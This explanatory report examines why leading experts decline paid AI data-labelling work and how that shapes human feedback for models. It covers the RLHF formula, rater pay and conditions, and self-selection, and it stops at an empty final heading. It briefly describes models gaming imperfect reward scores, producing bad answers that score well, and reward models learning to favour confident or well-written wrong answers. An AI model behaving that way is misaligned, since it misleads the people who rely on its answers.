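# Why top experts decline paid data labelling, and what that does to human feedback for AI

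## How human judgements train AI models, and who supplies them

In artificial intelligence, human feedback means the judgements, rankings, corrections and example answers that people supply to train or test a model. These people are called raters (also labellers or annotators). They usually work for pay, often through a data vendor, a company that recruits raters and sells their work to AI developers.

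Developers need raters because a language model's first training teaches it only to continue text, not to answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta at this early stage, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and produced George W. Bush's name, followed by the governor of Florida, a remark about John McCain and what looks like part of an almanac. Tülu 3 405B, which a research institute built by training the same base further, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. This further training is called post-training, and human judgement is one of its main ingredients.

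Almost anyone can tell which of those two answers is better. Fewer people can judge answers to harder questions, and a field's top experts rarely seem to take paid work judging them. How much that matters depends on how raters' judgements are used.

### How a choice becomes a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), it first became popular for simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers later applied it to language models.

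A rater sees a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second model on them, the reward model, which takes in a question with an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

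Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The scores of answers A and B to the same question are r_A and r_B, and exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 95% if it leads by three.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each comparison, the developer calculates the probability that the current scores give to the rater's actual choice, then adjusts the reward model to raise it. (The adjustment minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all comparisons.) *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Because only differences count, adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so a score does not measure correctness on a fixed scale.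 Giving each answer one number also ranks all the answers in a single order. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that such scores cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

In the last stage, the model being improved writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the first model to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point, because too much training on an imperfect score produces bad answers that score well. Raters take no part in this stage, but their earlier choices, through the reward model, still guide the model on questions that none of them judged. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way,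 using about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in the last stage.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or who rated it. Suppose four raters in five prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 points. Ten times as many raters of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without changing the gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

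### Example answers, rubrics and tests

Comparing answers is the easiest task for a rater, who only has to recognise the better one. Raters also write example answers, which the developer trains the model to imitate. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, imitation copies good behaviour without identifying what makes it good, whereas RLHF is meant to infer the aim behind the raters' choices. InstructGPT was trained first by imitation and then on comparisons.

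A scoring rubric is a written list of what a good answer to a particular question must contain, such as the right diagnosis and a warning about a drug interaction. The expert who writes it has to know in advance what matters, which is harder than picking the better answer. But the rubric can be reused, because another model can check any number of answers against it.

Experts also write tests, which are used to measure models rather than train them. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic work tasks, recruiters required at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the experts they recruited averaged 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. A mistake in such a test misleads people about how good a model is, but it does not change the model unless somebody trains on the test.

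Developers do not need a rater for questions whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result. Lambert describes training on these verifiable rewards as the newest part of post-training, in which RLHF is now one component among several. Raters are still needed for questions that a program cannot check.

### The InstructGPT contractors

Although the raters behind InstructGPT date from 2022, few groups of raters have been described as fully since. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the vendor Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers marked, looking for an average of about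 six out of seven. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The screening did not test knowledge of medicine, law or any other subject.

Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35. Ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's, two had a high school diploma, and none had a doctorate. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups.

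This was a sensible pool for the work. About 46% of the prompts were requests to write something (one illustrative prompt is for a short story about a bear who makes friends with a seal), and another 11% were requests for ideas. An attentive reader can judge the answers to such prompts. The choice of pool also worked. Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3, its predecessor, 85% of the time, and raters who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences.

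The arrangement was less suited to hard questions. The researchers generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, so the items that most needed an expert tended to drop out of the data. Raters who did not notice that they lacked the expertise might judge those items anyway, and get them wrong. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, but to save money, only one contractor judged most comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion to expose a mistake.

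### From crowd workers to specialists

Much less is publicly known about the raters behind current models. For *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families and found nothing on how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared its raters for GPT-4 or any later model. Anthropic's researchers described their crowd workers in 2022, but in later documents the company says little more than that several data work platforms engage and manage the workers.

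The remaining evidence comes mostly from vendors, sometimes through journalists, and it consistently suggests a shift towards expert labellers. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the vendor Invisible Technologies, says people used to think of the industry as "cat/dog, cat/dog" labelling. He says the labour pools now hold "way more PhDs", and a client may want 50 experts in computational biology overnight and usable data within a week. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the people whom Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* describes the same shift at Toloka, another vendor. Developers also hire directly. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relays reports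 that OpenAI was working with former investment bankers and with music students from Juilliard, and Fast Company Middle East puts the reported number of former bankers above 100.

It is unclear how complete the change is. Rutgers' account of a 2026 study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol probably overstates it in describing the era of simple annotation by low-paid workers as largely over. Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, told Fast Company Middle East that people with general knowledge still contribute, because models still need training on basic problems. Wolfe and Dangol studied the vendors' posts on X and 29 podcasts with their chief executives, which are good evidence of how vendors see the future but weaker evidence of who does the work now.

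Developers' reasons for the move are easier to establish. Models took over much of the easy labelling. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes the resulting problem as how to allocate limited expert effort, and its results favour using it on the difficult cases. The errors that remained were also harder for lay readers to see. A rater who cannot follow a doctoral-level proof can still say which of two proofs reads better, and the reward model then learns to score proofs by how well they read. Developers also have a commercial motive, because they want to sell models that do professional work. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios bluntly describe the aim as doing for free what junior employees do now and, later, what senior ones do.

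The requirements for labellers have kept rising. Osvald Nitski, a product manager at Mercor, told Fast Company Middle East that the company sometimes tries to recruit specific people because only a limited number of people worldwide qualify. He did not say how many agreed.

### Three kinds of rater

*Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, divides raters into generalists and subject-matter experts such as doctors and lawyers. That split is too coarse for this report's question, because it groups a doctor who passed a vendor's quiz with one who wrote a clinical guideline.

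In an invented case, a woman with a rare kidney disease has relapsed on the standard drug, and a model is asked whether her doctor should switch her to the newer one. Answer A recommends the switch, cites the current guideline, gives the dose and reads well. Answer B recommends a biopsy first, on the grounds that the trial behind the guideline left out patients with her form of the disease.

A lay person, with no training in the subject, can judge whether the answers are clear and polite, and will probably pick A. A credentialed specialist has a relevant degree, licence or work history, whatever her standing in the field. In this example she is a kidney doctor, who can check the dose and confirm that the guideline recommends the drug. She may also pick A, but for much better reasons. A top expert is one of the few people whose judgement on the question the field would trust most. Here she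 may have run the trial, in which case she would remember which patients it excluded and pick B.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A kidney doctor who had read the trial report closely would also pick B, and all three raters would mostly agree on routine questions. A person's category also depends on the question, so the woman who ran the trial is a lay person on a point of contract law. A vendor with a week to deliver can quickly check a licence or 14 years of employment, but it is much harder to check whether the field would defer to someone on the particular question being asked.

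### The argument in four premises

The claim that AI models are missing something important because the best judges decline labelling work depends on four premises, each of which could be false.

1. Top experts mostly decline the paid work. Direct evidence is thin, since vendors advertise the people who joined and have little reason to publicise refusals.

2. The people who accept differ from top experts in judgement. Absence alone does no harm. If the kidney doctor would have picked the same answer as the woman who ran the trial, the developer loses nothing by hiring the kidney doctor.

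3. The difference passes into the model. The mechanics of RLHF make this likely wherever no program can check the answer, and InstructGPT offers a small instance. It hedged too much, even on what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instruction to reward humility had led raters to favour hedging, which the reward model then picked up. They did not test the suspicion. They did split their raters into five groups, train reward models on four and try them on the fifth, and accuracy in predicting choices slipped only from 72.4% to 69.6%. So it mattered little which of the raters supplied the data, though they had all passed the same screening, and the result cannot be stretched to cover a group that knows far more.

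4. Other arrangements could obtain the missing judgements. Candidates include authorship, prizes, tools that researchers already use for their own work, and methods that need fewer expert judgements in the first place. If all of these fail as well, the gap may be real and there would still be little that a developer could do about it.

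## Why a leading expert turns the work down

Whether top experts decline paid rating depends partly on what else they could do with the time. The value of the best alternative is called the opportunity cost. An expert who weighed an offer coolly would accept it if

w + b > c + d

Here w is the pay for an hour's work, and b is the value to her of whatever else she gets out of it, such as interesting problems or the satisfaction of improving a tool that other doctors use. The opportunity cost is c, and d is the extra pay that would just persuade her to put up with everything she dislikes about the job. All four are in dollars an hour, and the lowest pay she would accept is c + d − b.

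This calculation is useful, even though nobody does it before deleting a recruiter's email, because it separates two explanations that call for different remedies. The pay may be too low for someone with her alternatives, or the job may be too unpleasant.

Advertised pay overstates w, because vendors do not pay for all the time the work takes. Suppose an expert accepts $250 an hour but first spends three unpaid hours on the interview, the contract and the software. She earns about $249 for each hour she puts in if she then works for 500 hours, but $192 if she works for ten. The unpaid set-up reduces hourly pay most for people who can spare only a few hours, a group that presumably includes most top experts.

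### Three experts and their hours

Developers and vendors advertise rates of $40 to $600 an hour for doctors. Duke Capital Partners' job listing *Medicine Tutor* offers $40 to $80, while Mozibox's *Distinguished Medical Expert AI Tutor* (2025) offers neurosurgeons $200 to $600. Mercor has offered dermatologists up to $250, according to Katie Bindley's Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint. Scale AI's platform Outlier offers American doctors up to $180, according to an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, summarised in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

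Rates vary a lot even within one specialty at one vendor. Mercor's *Domain Expert*, a radiology listing, pays $100 to $130, while its *Remote Radiology Expert* listing pays $175 to $375. Both pay more than Mercor's average across all fields, which is $86 an hour according to Fortune (2026), or $95 according to a Financial Times profile that Ben's Bites summarises.

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites Bloomberg's figures of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. The table below uses the $250, $400 and $170 rates. Every other number in it is invented to illustrate the calculation.

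| Expert, and what the hour would replace | Pay (w) | Other benefits (b) | Opportunity cost (c) | Dislikes (d) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist, a paid consultation | $250 | $20 | $400 | $50 | Declines, $180 short |
| Dermatologist, a free evening | $250 | $20 | $120 | $50 | Accepts, $100 to spare |
| Law partner, work for a client | $400 | $20 | $700 | $50 | Declines, $330 short |
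| Physics professor, an hour at her salary | $170 | $20 | $90 | $50 | Accepts, $50 to spare |
| Physics professor, her own research | $170 | $20 | $300 | $50 | Declines, $160 short |

The dermatologist might accept or decline the same offer depending on which hour she would give up, so her average income is a poor guide to her decision. A doctor on a fixed salary who rates answers at nine in the evening loses no pay, only free time. Some doctors accept that, including Melania Poonacha, who treats children in hospital in San Francisco and works ten hours a week for Mercor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

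The law partner's $700 represents only her share of what the firm would bill. Her partnership agreement may also bar outside work, in which case no rate would be enough. Lawyers with gaps in their diaries give up less income by taking on data labelling. Sara Kubik, who practises alone, told Bindley that she works for Mercor during slow months.

The physicist turns the work down even though it probably pays more per hour than her university job. At $170 an hour, a 2,000-hour year comes to $340,000, which few university physicists earn. She would accept if she valued every hour at her salary, but her research hours are probably worth more to her than that. A professor may have only a few hours a week left for research after teaching and committees, and her discoveries and reputation come from those hours.

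There is a rough figure for outside earnings, at least for software engineers. According to the recruiting firm Pin, senior engineers at funded start-ups and the largest technology companies routinely earn a total of $200,000 to $400,000 a year, which is $100 to $200 an hour over the same 2,000 hours. The top labelling rate PYMNTS gives for engineers, $120 an hour, is near the bottom of that range even before subtracting anything for what they dislike about the work.

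Vendors also seem to pay little extra for eminence. To join the pool in Mercor's *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, doctors need board certification and a current licence, but the company also welcomes final-year residents, who are still in training. "Where you trained matters less than whether you carry current clinical judgment," it tells applicants. A radiology job on the same page, now closed, paid $115 to $150. The top rate was only 30% above the bottom, whereas an hour of a department head's time may be worth several times an hour of a trainee's. The offer therefore looks worse the more eminent the doctor is, which affects who applies.

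### What there is to dislike

Most of the evidence comes from people who took the work. They can explain what is unpleasant about it, but not why others refused. The fullest account is a feature for The Verge by Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 raters. 凤凰网 carries a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

Raters get no public credit. Under one Mercor agreement that Dzieza describes, they may say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. A scientist's reputation depends on work that others know is hers, so a month of secret rating does nothing for it. But secrecy suits some people. Chris, a television writer, told Dzieza that he knows award-winning producers and directors who support their families this way and don't talk about it.

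The client is often secret as well. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that contractors sign "hefty non-disclosure agreements", and Fast Company Middle East found that raters often do not know whose model they are improving. Those who find out are not allowed to tell their colleagues, Dzieza reports. This secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle for a leading doctor than for a junior one, because medical journals and guideline panels usually ask experts who has paid them, and she cannot declare a payer she cannot identify. This may be changing, as Mercor now promises its physicians that each project listing will name the client.

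The interview may also put experts off, because software conducts it. Someone whom universities invite to lecture is unlikely to enjoy being assessed by a program, and may find it demeaning. The Turkish news site bianet describes avatars that judge how logically a candidate thinks from her cadence and pacing, and mentions PhD holders on Reddit who could not work out why they had failed to get a contract. Time is a minor concern, since Mercor estimates that the whole application takes about 20 minutes.

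Katya, one of Dzieza's interviewees, was a former journalist whose work in content marketing had dried up. She thought the automated interview looked like a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received another invitation and went through with it. She did so because her alternatives had become worse, and a top expert with a full diary is not usually in that position.

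Mercor requires its raters to install monitoring software called Insightful, which times their work to the second and tracks what they do on the computer. Raters can lose pay for time it classes as unproductive, and if they don't type for a few minutes, a prompt checks that they are working. This is a poor way to measure the work of someone thinking about a difficult diagnosis. Mercor monitors raters because it sells human judgement, and it told Bindley that it had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

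Confidentiality gives doctors and lawyers another reason for caution. According to bianet, Mercor faced several class actions in April 2026 after a security breach at a third party exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. Screenshots from a doctor or lawyer may show patients' records or clients' secrets, so both would have good professional grounds for not installing screenshot software on a work computer.

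Projects also end without warning. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor said it had been cancelled. Deniz, a consultant for Yandex, told bianet that he and about 30 teammates learned by email that a two-year project was over. Business Insider reports that Mercor ended a Meta project for thousands of contractors and soon offered them similar work at lower pay.

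Such stories are worse for people who depend on the money than for a salaried surgeon, who could lose the income without much trouble but could not be on call. Katya's second offer came on a Sunday evening, with an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed. Later, whole teams would drop what they were doing when new tasks appeared, and the tasks would quickly run out. Another rater, whom bianet calls Victoria, went from billing twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, while she sat refreshing the page without pay. If half of a rater's time is unpaid waiting, a rate of $150 an hour works out to $75.

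Some employers offer steadier hours but require many of them. The medicine tutor in the Duke listing must work at least 20 hours a week, ten of them on weekdays. The neurosurgery job on Mozibox requires 10 to 40. The neurosurgeons who are sent other neurosurgeons' hardest cases probably can't spare even ten hours every week.

How much judgement the work allows varies more than its critics suggest. The $100 to $130 radiology job involves grading findings with standard scoring tools and checking that records are complete, which would waste a leading radiologist's time. Physicians in Mercor's general pool use more judgement, because they are asked to flag advice that is "defensible in a textbook but wrong for the patient in front of you". OpenAI's questions could be demanding too. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* includes one about how best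 to test thousands of genetic variants on a budget under $50,000, which plenty of geneticists would enjoy debating. Whether an expert would refuse out of boredom therefore depends on the project, and she may not know much about it when she is deciding whether to sign up.

The contract alone can put people off. Laura Kittel, an academic, understood hers to grant an unnamed Mercor client royalty-free rights to her existing and future papers. When she asked for a change, an AI assistant called Melvin replied that the contract could not be amended. She told Bindley that it felt like "having a lot of your dignity taken away from you". Mercor says the clause covers only material that a worker chooses to use in a project. That is less alarming, but a top expert would still license any unpublished idea she used, and such an idea may be her most valuable contribution. Bindley does not record whether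 Kittel signed.

Outlier's terms also let the company withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides that a worker has broken the rules, and close an account at once for any reason, according to Posada's essay, which Cook cites in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*. A good lawyer would advise a client not to sign that. A clause against building rival AI systems would be worse for a computer scientist, since it could stop her from doing her job. It is hard to tell from outside how many raters' contracts contain one.

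Finally, experts may not want to train their own replacement. Mimi, a screenwriter, told Dzieza that an Emmy-winning documentary director had compared the work to a shovel for digging one's own grave. Mimi was doing it anyway because she is a single mother and needed the money. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, now spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising news articles written by AI. "If I were to stop doing this, would that stop it?" he asked Bindley, and said it would not.

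He is right about his own case. When thousands of people can do a task, one refusal changes nothing except the refuser's income. The argument is weaker for an expert whose judgement only a handful of people could supply, because her refusal might delay the work. But she is less likely than a junior colleague to lose her own job to a model, so if she refuses to protect jobs, it is probably out of loyalty to her profession.

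### Evidence that anyone has refused

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from academic and industry researchers who build datasets. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 of them between November 2023 and March 2024 for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024). One had offered $75 or $100 an hour for medical experts to label radiology data, and had trouble "finding and incentivizing" them.

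This is weak evidence because it is one person's experience, and it doesn't separate failing to find radiologists from finding ones who decline because of the pay or because they dislike the work. Zhao and colleagues were studying fairness in datasets, not the labour market for doctors, and they did not count refusals.

In other fields, though, OpenAI found at least 300 people to answer expert questions, such as the one about genetic variants, for the same $100 an hour, at about two hours a question, according to The Information. That rate is plausibly good pay for many people with doctorates in biology but poor pay for a radiologist. Mercor's later radiology listings offered higher rates, which fits this explanation but does not prove it, since the tasks may have been harder.

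Firms also refuse, and do so more openly. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that the labs' corporate customers do not want to hand over data that would let the labs automate much of their business. The labs therefore hire people who used to work at those companies. Foody is describing his own sales pitch, which is a reason for some caution. But if he is right, the labs mostly cannot hire the people who currently run such businesses, even those who would like to do the work, because an employer that withholds its data is unlikely to let senior staff sell their knowledge in the evenings.

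Confidentiality can also cause the opposite error, where outsiders count an expert who does the work among those who decline it. A famous oncologist who rated answers for a year would have to keep the details confidential, and might prefer not to mention the work at all, like the directors Chris knows. Vendors have some reason to advertise such people. Surge AI's experts include lawyers who argue before the Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records, according to Dzieza's feature in 凤凰网. Some are surely at or near the top of their fields, so the claim to test is that top experts accept much less often than their credentialed colleagues, not that they never accept.

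A vendor could easily test how pay and working conditions affect whether experts accept the work. It could list, say, 600 kidney doctors, rank them by how often their colleagues cite or consult them, and offer each the same ten hours of work at a randomly chosen rate between $150 and $1,000. Comparing acceptance at each rate across the ranking would show how steeply the pay they require rises with standing. Naming the client and removing monitoring for half of the doctors would show how much of that pay compensates for conditions they dislike. Journalists' published interviews cannot answer either question because they are mostly with people who said yes.

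### Could the labs simply pay more?

At $1,000 an hour, 1,000 hours of top experts' time would cost $1 million. The recruiting guide *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs* reports that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated data, so the experts would cost about 0.1% of a lab's annual data spending. The guide credits its figure to "TIME via micro1", and micro1 is a vendor that benefits if the market looks large. Even if labs spent a tenth as much, the experts would cost only about 1% of the total. Fortune reports that Mercor, another vendor, pays its contractors about $2 million a day, so $1 million would cover about half a day of those payments.

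A thousand hours covers 500 questions at OpenAI's two hours a question, which is enough for a good test but small for a training set. Covering InstructGPT's roughly 31,000 prompts at the same pace would take 62,000 hours and cost $62 million, or about 6% of the reported budget. That is a lot of money, but a lab that thought the work important could afford it.

The lab would have trouble finding enough experts. If each gave two hours a week for 50 weeks of the year, it would need 620 of them. For a rare kidney disease, there may be fewer than 20 doctors whose judgement the field would trust most. Higher pay might persuade more of them to take part or work longer, but it cannot produce more experts in time for the next model.

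The objection is strong for small quantities, though, and some vendors already pay close to this rate. According to Pin, Surge AI pays venture capital partners and start-up chief executives $500 to $1,000 an hour to evaluate business strategy, and pays medical fellows $250 to $450 an hour. Most rates for doctors and scientists are still much lower.

The most likely reason developers don't pay enough to attract leading experts is that they already get as many qualified applicants as they want. Business Insider reports falling pay across major AI firms, and Dzieza's interviewees describe the same thing. Katya's third project was nearly identical to her first, but harder, and paid $8 an hour less. Developers would not be cutting pay if they were short of acceptable raters. They may believe a competent kidney doctor is good enough, or have no quick way to tell her apart from the woman who ran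 the trial.

Many top experts may never have received a serious offer to turn down. Surge AI seeks professors from top-ranking institutions and promises them a part in shaping the model's "intellectual DNA", but it asks them to email their background to a general recruitment address and names no rate. If a professor doesn't reply, that is weak evidence of how she would respond to a call from a researcher who needed her and offered $1,000 an hour.

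### When payment drives out other motives

Another objection to paying more is that money can undermine the motives that make people work carefully. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, accept that higher pay generally produces more effort, but they worry about relying on it alone. They point out that Wikipedia editors and open-source software contributors work unpaid and produce some of the best material that AI developers have.

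Their main experimental evidence is a study of preschool children that Lepper and others published in 1973. All the children already liked drawing. The researchers promised a reward to one group and delivered it, surprised a second group with a reward, and gave a third group nothing. Afterwards, the children who had drawn for a promised reward spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the others. Judges also rated their drawings slightly worse. One explanation is that the children came to see drawing as something they did for the reward. Another is that the promise made it feel like an obligation.

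Few experts already rate model answers for fun, so unlike these children, they have little enthusiasm for payment to spoil. The finding is more relevant to things experts do for free, such as reviewing papers or answering a colleague's question. Suppose a research group asks a mathematician who admires it to spend an hour checking a proof. She values the hour's interest and goodwill at $300 (b), and her opportunity cost and dislikes together come to $250 (c + d), so she accepts without pay. Now suppose the group offers her $100, and the favour starts to feel like a job, so b falls to $100. The pay and b total $200, which is less than $250, so she declines.

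At $200 an hour she would accept again, since $200 + $100 is more than $250. Every increase in pay would fail only if her other benefits kept falling by at least a dollar for each extra dollar, and they can't fall any further once b reaches zero. So this effect can explain why a modest fee fails where a polite request would have worked, but not why $1,000 an hour would fail.

Another argument from Santy and colleagues fits the vendors better. They suggest that as people lose interest in the work, platforms raise pay and tighten control to maintain quality, and workers respond by finishing tasks as fast as they can. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail specialist, had to write requests that a model would get wrong. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to change her request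 so that they could not answer it. Her case supports the argument about control, but it does not show that higher pay does harm, because pay at Mercor was generally falling as demands rose.

Dislikes are therefore cheaper to change. If an expert's opportunity cost is $300 an hour, her dislikes come to $150 and her other benefits to $50, she will not work for less than $400 an hour. Suppose a researcher at the lab calls her instead of using the automated interview, tells her who the client is, drops the monitoring and lets her choose her hours. If that cuts her dislikes to $30, she will accept $280. Monitoring makes some sense for a vendor with 30,000 contractors, most of whom it has never met, but a lab that wants ten particular people can check their work by talking to them. The lab can also increase her other benefits (b), for instance by offering authorship or a prize.

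## Who does the work instead

A vendor can hire only the specialists who say yes, and they may differ from the rest of their field. Economists call it self-selection when a group differs from the population because its members chose to join. This can happen even if the vendor turns no one away.

Adverse selection is the narrower problem of good sellers leaving because the buyer cannot see quality. Suppose one kidney doctor's judgement is worth $600 an hour to a developer and another's is worth $200. The better doctor would accept $450 and the other $150. If the developer cannot tell them apart, it will offer no more than their average value, $400, so the better doctor declines. When the developer realises who is left, it cuts its offer to $200 or less. It would have paid the better doctor $500 if it could have identified her. If she had wanted $1,500, she would have declined even if the developer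 had known how good she was, and that would be self-selection without adverse selection.

Screening is the use of tests and checks to choose among applicants. It can reduce adverse selection by revealing some of the quality that the buyer could not see, but it cannot select specialists who never applied.

### Ten specialists and three rates of pay

The ten specialists in this table are invented. Skill is the number of hard cases, out of 100, that each judges correctly. The value of their time is the lowest hourly pay they would accept. In one column, more skilled specialists have more valuable time. The other column reorders the same ten amounts so that skill and the value of time are almost unrelated.

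| Specialist | Skill | Value of time, if it rises with skill | Value of time, if unrelated to skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | $60 | $90 |
| Ben | 55 | $90 | $300 |
| Carla | 60 | $130 | $130 |
| Dev | 65 | $170 | $800 |
| Eva | 70 | $220 | $220 |
| Femi | 75 | $300 | $550 |
| Grace | 80 | $400 | $1,500 |
| Hugo | 85 | $550 | $170 |
| Ines | 90 | $800 | $400 |
| Jun | 95 | $1,500 | $60 |

Suppose the value of people's time rises with their skill. At $100 an hour, only Ana and Ben accept, and their average skill is 52.5. At $250, the first five accept and the average is 60. At $600, eight accept and the average is 67.5, but Ines and Jun, the two best judges, still decline. A developer might reasonably conclude that higher pay was solving the problem, because the average rose with each increase.

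Recruiting Ines and Jun through an advertised rate is very expensive, because everyone else gets the higher rate too. Eight people at $600 an hour cost $4,800, and all ten at $1,500 cost $15,000. Adding the two of them therefore costs another $10,200 an hour, or $5,100 each. Private offers of $800 and $1,500 would have been enough to recruit them, but the developer would first have to know who they are.

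Now suppose skill and the value of time are unrelated. At $100, Ana and Jun accept, and their average is 72.5. The average is 72 at $250 and 72.5 again at $600. Higher pay brings in more raters but doesn't raise their average, and Jun, the best judge, accepts even the lowest rate.

In medicine and law, an expert's time probably tends to get more expensive with skill, since patients and clients pay more for a specialist with a great reputation. The link between skill and the price of time is weaker in the humanities, where a brilliant medieval historian may earn about the same as an ordinary one, or have no university salary at all. Retirement weakens the link in any field, because a retired judge, for example, has kept most of her skill and has far more free time.

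### The people who accept

According to bianet, the workforce includes professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers, full-time workers adding a second income and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Interviewees in the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint fit that description. Laura Kittel, the academic who objected to her contract, was looking for nonprofit and government jobs. Katie Williams, who studied video editing, applied for a job that Mercor advertised as video editor and has spent about six months captioning clips and rating videos made by AI.

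It is harder to say how many people of each kind there are. Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that about 200,000 Americans across the industry earned money from the work in 2024. This figure is rough because it combines data from Scale AI with an estimate of the American market that ranges from $2.7 billion to $5 billion.

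In October 2025, Oxford Economics emailed a survey to a random selection of American raters on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and kept 914 responses after removing careless or incomplete ones. Scale AI paid for the study and helped prepare the questions, and answering was voluntary, so the results may be biased in the platform's favour. They are still the most detailed figures on raters' backgrounds.

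These raters are well educated. About 84% have at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce. About 32% have a master's or professional degree as their highest qualification, and 9% have a doctorate. But most of their work is not specialised. Just over half contribute mainly to language, creative writing or general projects, while 6% work mainly on biology and 5% on mathematics. In the survey, 94% chose attention to detail as one of the skills that matter most for the job, and only 39% chose expertise in a subject.

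Only half of the raters surveyed have a full-time job, a part-time job or a business of their own. The study's headline claim that 94% have other professional or educational activities is misleading, because the figure includes full-time parents and carers (10%), retired people (3%) and freelancers looking for a job (16%). Nearly a third of those with jobs or businesses, or about 16% of everyone surveyed, said they were in senior management or leadership. Some of them may be self-employed people with nobody to manage, but the workforce isn't made up entirely of people with nothing else to do.

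*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, gives a bleaker picture. The two organisations surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents' median pay was $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The organisers circulated the survey on social media and through worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Many respondents worked for vendors such as Telus, where at least some of the work is rating search results, so not all of them were doing the jobs that Mercor advertises to doctors.

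The two surveys nevertheless found similar proportions of raters with other work. In the union's sample, 55% had at least one other job, and Oxford Economics found that half had a job or business. In another survey, described by UCLA Anderson Review, about 60% of people active on several crowdwork platforms did the work alongside other work. None of these samples represents all raters, but they have different faults, and all three suggest that the work is a second income for around half of raters or more.

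Rater pools outside the United States can be quite different. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate computers, used a vendor's pool with 56% of its raters in India, 24% in Nigeria and the rest in Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. For technical tasks, the vendor generally wanted raters with coding experience and at least a bachelor's degree with an engineering focus. It also recruited a "non-technical" pool, in which 40% of raters had engineering degrees. These requirements seem sensible for judging whether a program has used a computer properly, but they do little to identify the world's best engineers.

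None of the surveys measures raters' standing among their colleagues, so the number of top experts among them is unknown. A doctorate is the closest measure available, but millions of people have one, so it doesn't identify the top experts.

Self-selection continues after people join. Victoria, the communications expert whose hours collapsed, left after a little over two months because she thought her time would be better spent looking for consulting work or a staff job. Raters with good prospects elsewhere have more reason to leave than those without them, so a vendor could recruit excellent people and lose them first. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that the median worker had been with her current employer for a year.

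### Why screening cannot fill the gap

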